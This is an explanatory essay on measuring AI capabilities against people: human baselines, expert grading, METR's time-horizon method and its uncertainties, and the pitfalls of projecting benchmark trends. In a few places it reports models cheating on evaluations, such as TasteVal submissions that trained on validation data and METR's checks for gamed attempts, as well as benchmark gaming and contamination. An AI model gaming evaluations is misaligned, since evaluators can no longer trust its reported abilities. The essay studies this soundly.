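For tasks that take weeks, evaluators often cannot afford enough human attempts for a useful comparison. They can instead ask experts how long the work would take. Patwardhan's team did this for GDPval, whose longest tasks take several weeks, and multiplied the estimated times by typical wages to put a dollar value on each task. Evaluators can use such an estimate to judge how much work a model might save, but not how often people would have succeeded or how good their work would have been. Experts can also misjudge the time, though the times that METR measures by having people do the tasks are noisy too.

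When nobody in a baseline solves a task, the human score is zero, but that is weak evidence that people can't do the task. If eight independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, using a one-sided 95% limit. After 30 failures, it could be nearly 10%. A task that one specialist in ten can solve is well within human ability, even if nobody in a small baseline solves it.

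*TasteVal* avoided this problem by using tasks with a continuous score and requiring that an expert could do far better than a simple starting solution within the time limit. Partial credit lets evaluators compare two incomplete attempts, but it may not help much in predicting who would finish first, because the last step of a hard problem can be harder than all the others.

If evaluators have no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to explain why and to offer another point of comparison. They could ask a panel of experts which scores would be worrying, or show that the model is weaker than an existing frontier model. If models are compared only with one another, each can look acceptable next to the last one while all of them become dangerous, a problem *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls ratcheting.

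In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person has managed to find. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need no human competitor, because more than a century and a half of failed attempts have already shown how hard the problem is. Such a check is an extremely reliable test of whether the proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The method doesn't measure how often a model or a mathematician would succeed on similar problems, or whether a theorem is worth proving. Most work outside mathematics and software has no formal statement to check.

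Evaluators can instead measure what happens when someone uses the work, as *TasteVal* did with experiments. But a system can raise a measured score without doing what the evaluator wanted. *TasteVal*'s auditors looked for such cheating, and 33% of the invalid submissions they found involved training on the validation data. They flagged none of the final submissions from the best current models. Measuring outcomes also favors work that gives quick results, as *TasteVal*'s tasks do by design. Evaluators might wait years for the outcome of a new drug or a school reform, and many other causes would affect that outcome.

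### When the model is better than its graders

The remaining substitute is expert preference, which works for reports, designs and other products with no single right answer. Patwardhan and colleagues note that it has no maximum score, since evaluators could replace the human work that models are compared with by work from ever stronger models. But a model can lose for being right about something the experts misunderstand, as with Anthropic's TASTE benchmark.

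Medicine may already be close to this point. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes HealthBench, which scores answers against 48,000 medical criteria. Doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring doctors. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own, and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. This agreement is good evidence that it grades as a doctor would, but weaker evidence that its grades are right where models know more than doctors.

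*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample. This is sensible as long as people are reliable judges of the work, but once they aren't, an AI grader could fail the check because it is more accurate than they are.

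Asking more experts may not help, because they can share the same mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experts to predict which version of a web page had done better in a real experiment with visitors. The experts agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, but they were right only 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote got 24 of 50 cases right. Measuring their agreement could not have revealed this problem. By the same formula as for repeated answers from one person, the 15 experts were equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8 independent ones. A page's appearance may reveal little about how visitors will respond, so experts are probably much better at judging a spreadsheet or a diagnosis.

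Graders who are less accurate than an AI can still improve on its ratings when the two are combined. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the odds of a correct rating from a majority vote of people were only about a quarter of the odds from AI alone. Yet combining human and AI ratings gave odds about 1.5 times those of AI alone, so people must have caught some errors that the AI missed. Combining ratings helps only while people and the AI make different mistakes, and checking whether they do requires knowing the right answers.

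Evaluators can test graders before relying on their judgments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts an earlier method by Kaplan, who checked whether it found no difference between two samples from the same model and whether it detected known differences. Evaluators could similarly give graders pairs of equally good work and work with planted errors. If graders miss errors that would matter to a client or a patient, their preference for a model's work is not evidence that the model has surpassed people.

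## Measuring models by how long a task takes a person

Most evaluators who use a human baseline compare people's scores with a model's. METR instead measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people, then estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks take people from one second to about 30 hours, so a single scale covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of 2026. The scale makes progress easy to picture, but people often misunderstand what a 12-hour horizon means.

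### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization produces these numbers. METR starts with a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The early 2026 version has 228 tasks, including 66 very short ones and five research problems from RE-Bench. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is correct.

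METR then pays professionals in the relevant field to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 5. If METR has no usable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time the task took someone during quality checks.

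When a new model comes out, METR connects it to a scaffold and adjusts the setup on a separate set of tasks. The resulting agent attempts each task in the suite about six to eight times. Software and human reviewers check the attempts for cheating, and the reviewers correct the affected scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR assumes that if a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

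p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Each task has a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

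Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, it would be 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

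At 99%, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limits that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model's score to 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

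METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's time horizon by bootstrapping. It randomly samples from its existing task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

### What a time horizon does not measure

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

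A 50% time horizon of 12 hours also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts were independent, a model should have passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Trying again therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests, and a user who knows which tasks a model can do may get much better than even odds.

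A time horizon also doesn't mark the task length at which a model's success rate crosses people's. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, so the horizon does not depend on how often people succeed. The model in the example would complete 53% of ten-hour tasks, which are shorter than its horizon. It would be less reliable than people if they complete 70% of those tasks, and more reliable if they complete only 30%. To find the crossover point, evaluators would need to measure people's success rate at each task length, under a stated time limit, and compare it with the model's. They would also have to decide how to credit the model for being faster.

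METR times people who are new to each task, so their times are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what an employee who knows the project would need. The difference is large in software, where someone familiar with the code may need minutes for a change that takes an outsider hours. METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job.

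Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for writing software but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Models have improved since, but a headline horizon still applies only to work like that in the suite.

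Even within software, a company cannot delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot. Kwa also notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model might need help half as often, but its failures might be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

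### How the measured trend has changed

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Both rows of this table include models released up to late 2025.

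| Version | Tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Doubling time since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 14 | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| January 2026 | 228 | 31 | 197 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the choice of starting year than on the version. In the January version, it is 197 days or 89 days depending on the starting year, which means horizons grow 3.6-fold or 17-fold a year. The January "since 2019" figure reuses the original estimates for the oldest models, so it could hardly have changed much.

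The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth even though the models were largely the same. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes made the trend steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. METR also changed its testing software, but that had little effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent acceleration would come from the choice of tasks.

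On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that had made every curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added no new models to the published chart until it had built a longer suite.

### The November 2026 results

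The longer suite came out on 20 November. It includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The doubling time in the original chart was seven months, though some press reports gave it as four, which is closer to the later trend for models since 2023. Estimates in the January version ranged from 2.9 to 6.5 months depending on the starting year,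 so the new figure alone doesn't show whether progress has sped up.

A work week is about 40 hours, which is at the high end of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 and well below her March guess. Both comparisons are inexact because she was forecasting results on software tasks like those in the earlier suite.

METR also asked models to design evaluations, which requires judgment. Its staff found none of the designs useful, yet according to Newsroom America, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. By METR's own wording, which deserves more weight than either press summary, models have clearly progressed to roughly the minimum standard. A design could meet that standard without being one METR would want to use, which may explain why the accounts conflict.

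In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Because this compares models with people directly, it is better evidence than a time horizon for judging when models surpass people, though only for one narrow kind of judgment. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

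The timing of these results is relevant to whether evaluators can measure abilities as they appear. More than six months passed between the last result on the old suite and the first on the new one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 3.4-fold in that time. METR can test a model in two weeks when its tasks are hard enough, but replacing tasks that had become too easy took much longer.

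### How uncertain the horizons are

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon has a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Opus 4.6 succeeded so often that METR had few tasks hard enough to locate the point where it fails half the time. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least reliable. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

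In March 2026, Alexander Barry did a study for METR of how much the results depend on the choice of analysis. Most reasonable changes to the analysis lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models. These are the effects for Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to such changes.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | up to 35% shorter | up to 100% longer |
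| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter | about 25% shorter |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10–15% shorter | little change |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | 25–40% shorter | perhaps 20% longer |

The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on these, so a few failures make the whole curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

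Barry also checked how well each method predicted results on families of tasks it had not seen. Giving every model the same slope β produced the best predictions. If β is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about how models compare. Differences between models in the ratio of the two horizons may then be mostly noise. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, whereas Barry's alternative curves at most doubled them.

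The result for private tasks raises a different worry, that a developer could have trained a model on the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not done so, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench problems. Almost all of the model's improvement over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from just five RE-Bench tasks, which are optimization problems, a type Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Barry suspects that the drop from about 12 hours to just over 7 only shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

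Errors in task lengths can lead to overstated horizons. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks rank among the longest partly because their lengths were overestimated, so models that can do them get horizons that are too long. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more random error to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% with METR's usual curve, but the method is very uncertain. Applying the correction and using only private tasks gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the very bottom of the published interval.

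Someone who gives up on a task after six hours has shown that it takes them longer than that, but METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Combined with Barry's 36% reduction, this would leave Opus 4.6's horizon about 6% to 18% below the published figure. This estimate is rough because the two corrections may overlap.

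The larger uncertainty is about whom METR timed. ErnestScribbler calculated that every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's workers were all faster or all slower than they should be by as much as one person typically differs from another. A 12-hour horizon could then become 5 or 28 hours. More testing of models would not reveal this error, because it is in the human times.

### Why the doubling time is more reliable

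In the same reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Moss used another statistical method and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which agrees well with METR's 131 days for models since 2023.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the doubling time, and the change would be larger for a shorter trend. For example, horizons might appear to have grown ten-thousandfold, which is about 13 doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, there were really only 12 doublings, and the true doubling time is about 8% longer. If a recent trend covers only four apparent doublings, the same error reduces them to three, and the true doubling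 time is a third longer. Evidence that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 is therefore much stronger than evidence that the growth has recently accelerated.

Such an error is plausible. Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, has pointed out that the lengths of most long tasks are estimates, so a consistent mistake in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. An error could also make growth look slower than it is. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest workers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

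Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They replaced it with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and used the same spline for all 26 models. Their two versions predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard approach on all twelve measures they tried.

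The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch mostly affects GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the spline and METR's curve give almost the same results.

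Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. The steady rise on METR's chart therefore looks like a real rise in ability at these tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong. But difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. Moss found that four reasonable models of the growth fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

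Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's suite. On questions about videos, METR found little relation between human time and whether models succeeded. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict success either, though price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. Kwa still doesn't know why. Before using time horizons in a new field, an evaluator should check that models do worse on tasks that take people longer.

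### Tasks that take people weeks or months

Cotra doubts that time horizons still work as a measure for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long software project splits fairly easily into parts, and a project that takes years of labor nearly always should be split. METR already does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. Much of what we call a year of work may similarly be a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each.

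If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that can be done without knowledge of the whole could take two months. Still, agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. By March 2026, agents with measured horizons of only about 12 hours had built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), projects that would take one person weeks or months.

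Cotra's best candidate for a task that really takes a year was a mathematician working on a hard conjecture. Six months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days, which suggests that many agents can share some of even that kind of work. A single agent's time horizon would have poorly predicted what the group could do.

Researchers also haven't agreed on what a horizon of several years means. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's earlier suite can't settle this because none of its tasks involve an extended exchange with a person. Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by how many days a large team would need, rather than how long one person would take. That fits long projects better, but timing large teams would be very expensive, so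 evaluators would probably have to estimate most of the times, as METR already does for most tasks of eight hours or more.

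## What goes wrong when benchmark trends are projected forward

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the trend is easy to extend. The calculation needs a starting horizon, a target, a doubling time and an assumption about whether the doubling time will change. METR's method does not force the line to stay straight. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates when it estimates a model's horizon, so the exponential growth is only an observed pattern.

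### From a work week to a working year

If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months, it reaches h after D × log₂(h/h₀) months. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish week-long tasks, which suggests a starting value of 40 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach it in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original chart, they would reach it in about 40 months, in early 2030.

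| Assumption | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon is 40 hours today, 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Horizon is really 80 hours | 4.6 | 17 months | 33 months |
| Horizon is really 20 hours | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 80% success, slope of 1 | 7.6 | 28 months | 54 months |
| 80% success, slope of 0.6 | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

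If the starting value is off by a factor of two, the projected date shifts by one doubling time, however distant the target is. Errors of that size are quite possible. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for unusually fast or slow workers, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster doubling rate and eight at the slower.

Requiring 80% success adds 2/β doublings under METR's formula, where β is the slope of the model's success curve. That is two doublings for a slope of 1 and 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.6's slope of about 0.6.

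The projected date also depends on which tasks an 80% success rate applies to. In Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, if the doubling time stays constant, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028. For 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length, the date is February 2029. Someone who wants to delegate varied work needs 80% success on tasks picked at random, and the date for that is October 2030. It is later because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

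### Different curves through the same points

Exponential growth eventually runs into limits, and many technologies have followed an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. The standard (logistic) S-curve is 10% below the exponential it started on when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below at half its ceiling.

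According to Kwa's January note for METR, the error bars on a model's horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A slowdown might therefore not show up in the result for a single new model until horizons were halfway to the ceiling. It would show up somewhat earlier in results for a series of models.

METR does not fit an S-curve, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. The data can rule out some other shapes, though. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date.

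Moss tried four other curves, using newer data, and could not choose between them. With a constant doubling time, models would reach a horizon of 125 years in July 2032. (Moss chose 125 years because a forecast of when AI will automate coding uses that figure.) With two kinds of accelerating growth, they would reach it in December 2029 or June 2030. With the fourth curve, which levels off, they would almost never reach even one month. The data were evidence against growth that is already gradually slowing, but did not rule out a ceiling that models had not yet approached.

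Small changes in the doubling time add up in the same way. The next table starts from 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| A working year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
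| 125 working years | 26 months | 45 months | 84 months |

In the first column, even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually speed up like this, since a fully general AI would have no limit on the length of task it could do. But there is little data on how strong the effect will be. Kwa notes that changing the parameter for its strength in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

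### Scores that stop at 100%

Most benchmarks report a percentage, and a straight line projected through the scores soon passes 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 80.9% in about a year, and another rise of the same size would take it to 107%.

Forecasters can avoid this by projecting the odds of success. Those odds rose from about 1.2 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1, and multiplying them by the same factor again gives a score of 94%. That score is possible, but the projection assumes that every task can be solved. If 5% of the tasks have faulty tests, scores will level off near 95% however good the models become, and a forecaster could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress.

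METR calculates time horizons from passes and failures on a fixed set of tasks, even though much of their appeal is that hours have no upper limit. In a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, a METR employee attributed the exponential trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rose at a roughly steady rate. Another reader gave the raw scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

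The same progress can therefore be correctly described as a gain of nine points or a tripling in hours, but the two descriptions lead to very different projections. The score cannot rise above 100%, while the trend in hours can continue only if evaluators keep adding longer tasks and the difficulty for models keeps increasing with task length in the same regular way. Evaluators have not yet tested whether it does for tasks that take a person a year.

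### Choosing the tasks and training for them

Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark builders, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. This is sensible, since a test that every model passes or every model fails is uninformative, but it favors abilities that are about to improve. If builders leave out tasks that look hopeless for the next decade, scores on the remaining tasks will rise faster than AI's ability at work in general.

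METR also needs tasks that a program can grade, and developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning. Kwa says that to avoid overstating what models can do in practice, METR would essentially have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

*How to game the METR plot* shows how easily a developer could move the trend line. During 2025, the best models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length, so one more success raised the pass rate in that range by seven percentage points. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. OpenAI had openly targeted similar skills when it trained its Codex models.

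Developers have commercial reasons to want models that are good at software, and the critique does not accuse them of training to improve their position on METR's chart. Their motive makes little difference to a projection, because the trend shows how fast models improve at what developers are working on, and extending it assumes that they will keep working on the same things. Applying the trend to other work is riskier still. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such projections greatly exceed what AI can do on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

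Test questions can also leak into training data, for example when someone posts them online with their answers. Suppose a model could solve 70% of a benchmark without having seen any answers, but has memorized the answers to a random tenth of it. Its score will be 73% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70). Around that level on METR's suite, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored five points apart and their time horizons differed by one doubling, so three extra points would correspond to more than half a doubling.

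If the same share of test questions leaks into every model's training data, all scores rise and the slope of the trend changes little. If the share grows from one model to the next, progress looks faster than it is. This is more likely with a popular public test, because copies of it accumulate. When evaluators then switch to new questions, scores drop and AI progress seems to have stalled.

Private tasks are the best protection against leaks. Barry found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% on METR's private tasks. Even if leaks caused the whole drop, correcting for them would delay a projected date by less than three months at the current pace. Leaks matter more when comparing two models or checking whether a model has just passed a human baseline.

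### When training methods change

A trend reflects the methods that developers used while it lasted. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over this period, developers introduced reasoning models and greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

Such a change can make a projection wrong even when it is based on years of good data. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached six hours by November 2026 and 40 hours in the middle of 2028. Instead, it reached 40 hours in about 20 months, half the projected time. METR's tasks changed in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the new tasks are unlikely to explain a difference of more than sixfold.

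The same reasoning can make the faster trend look temporary. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a computing budget that grows fourfold a year, developers can expand it 400-fold in the first year by giving it almost the whole budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget. A burst of progress from this source would therefore fade even if spending kept growing at the same rate. Evaluators cannot tell from the chart whether something else, such as AI that speeds up AI research, would then replace it.

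Forecasters who model these causes explicitly don't get stable dates either. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and the other forecasters on the team all expected this to happen in 2027. They had good reason to respond to surprising evidence, but anyone who had planned around the August date would have had to change their plans within three months.

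### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Models saturate a typical benchmark within a few years, which is too short for a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining results from many benchmarks. It assumes that each model m has a single capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

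A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores.

This lets evaluators compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, and a new model scores 50% on the hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Its ability is therefore two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is three units harder, so the new model is three units ahead of the old one.

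Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI can draw on many more benchmarks than time horizons can, but its units have no meaning outside the index. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable. Equal gaps in score reflect equal gaps in capability only if the formula correctly describes how scores rise on every benchmark. The index ranks models well, but a bend in its trend is weaker evidence because a different formula could straighten it.

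The choice of benchmarks could also explain some of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in the ECI around the time reasoning models arrived. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared then too, and adding them to the ECI gives more weight to what these models do best. METR's suite also emphasizes such skills, so its agreement with the ECI is not fully independent confirmation of the acceleration.

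### Placing people on the index

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to an earlier version of this scale. It collected published human scores, sorted the people into groups, and treated each group as another model. It then extended a straight line through the three best models at each date to estimate when AI would reach the highest group.

| Group | Position on the scale | Human scores available | When models reached it |
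|---|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | 3 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | 4 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 3 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | Not yet reached by GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 2 | Projected for October 2027 |

The 95% interval for the last date runs from May 2027 to March 2028. That seems far too narrow, given that the position of top performers is based on only two scores. One is a top player's 90% on GeoBench, a geography game. The other is 90% on MATH by a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medalist's score covers problems of every level, but the Lab used it for the hardest level alone.

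The projected line rises by about 0.8 units a year after GPT-5. If top performers were half a unit higher or lower, the projected date would move by seven or eight months. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, half a unit is the difference between scoring 90% and 94%, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could move the date by most of the interval's width.

The committee level is no more reliable. One of its two figures is the eight teams' combined score of 35% in the FrontierMath contest, which Epoch AI's reweighting raises to 52%. The other, from a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a test score.

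People also don't fit well on a scale designed for models. The Lab removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense, because the full set placed average people above domain experts. The average people had taken the common-sense tests, which were hard for models, while the experts had mostly taken science tests. A single scale can't represent difficulty for both people and models when different questions are hard for each. The Lab is working on a version with several scales, and it warns that a model that reaches the level of domain experts on these tests can't necessarily replace them at work.

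The October 2027 date is therefore best read as a rough estimate for technical questions with definite answers, not for everything that top performers do. The Lab's more lasting contribution may be showing how few human scores exist. If the same specialists took easy, medium and hard tests in several fields, evaluators could place them on the scale much more reliably.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

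Someone who rejects a trend line still needs another basis for a forecast, and expert judgment has not been clearly better. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

Arguments that progress will suddenly break from a trend can also be wrong. Greenblatt had found reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Extending the seven-month trend from March's 50-minute horizon would have given nearly an hour and a half. That estimate was less than one doubling too low, while the eight-hour estimate was almost two doublings too high.

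LEAP's experts might also have done better by simply extending a trend line, if they had chosen the right trend. Their median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR had measured a horizon nearly that long before the survey closed. A seven-month doubling time gives almost exactly the experts' figure, while METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days would have given about 5.5 hours.

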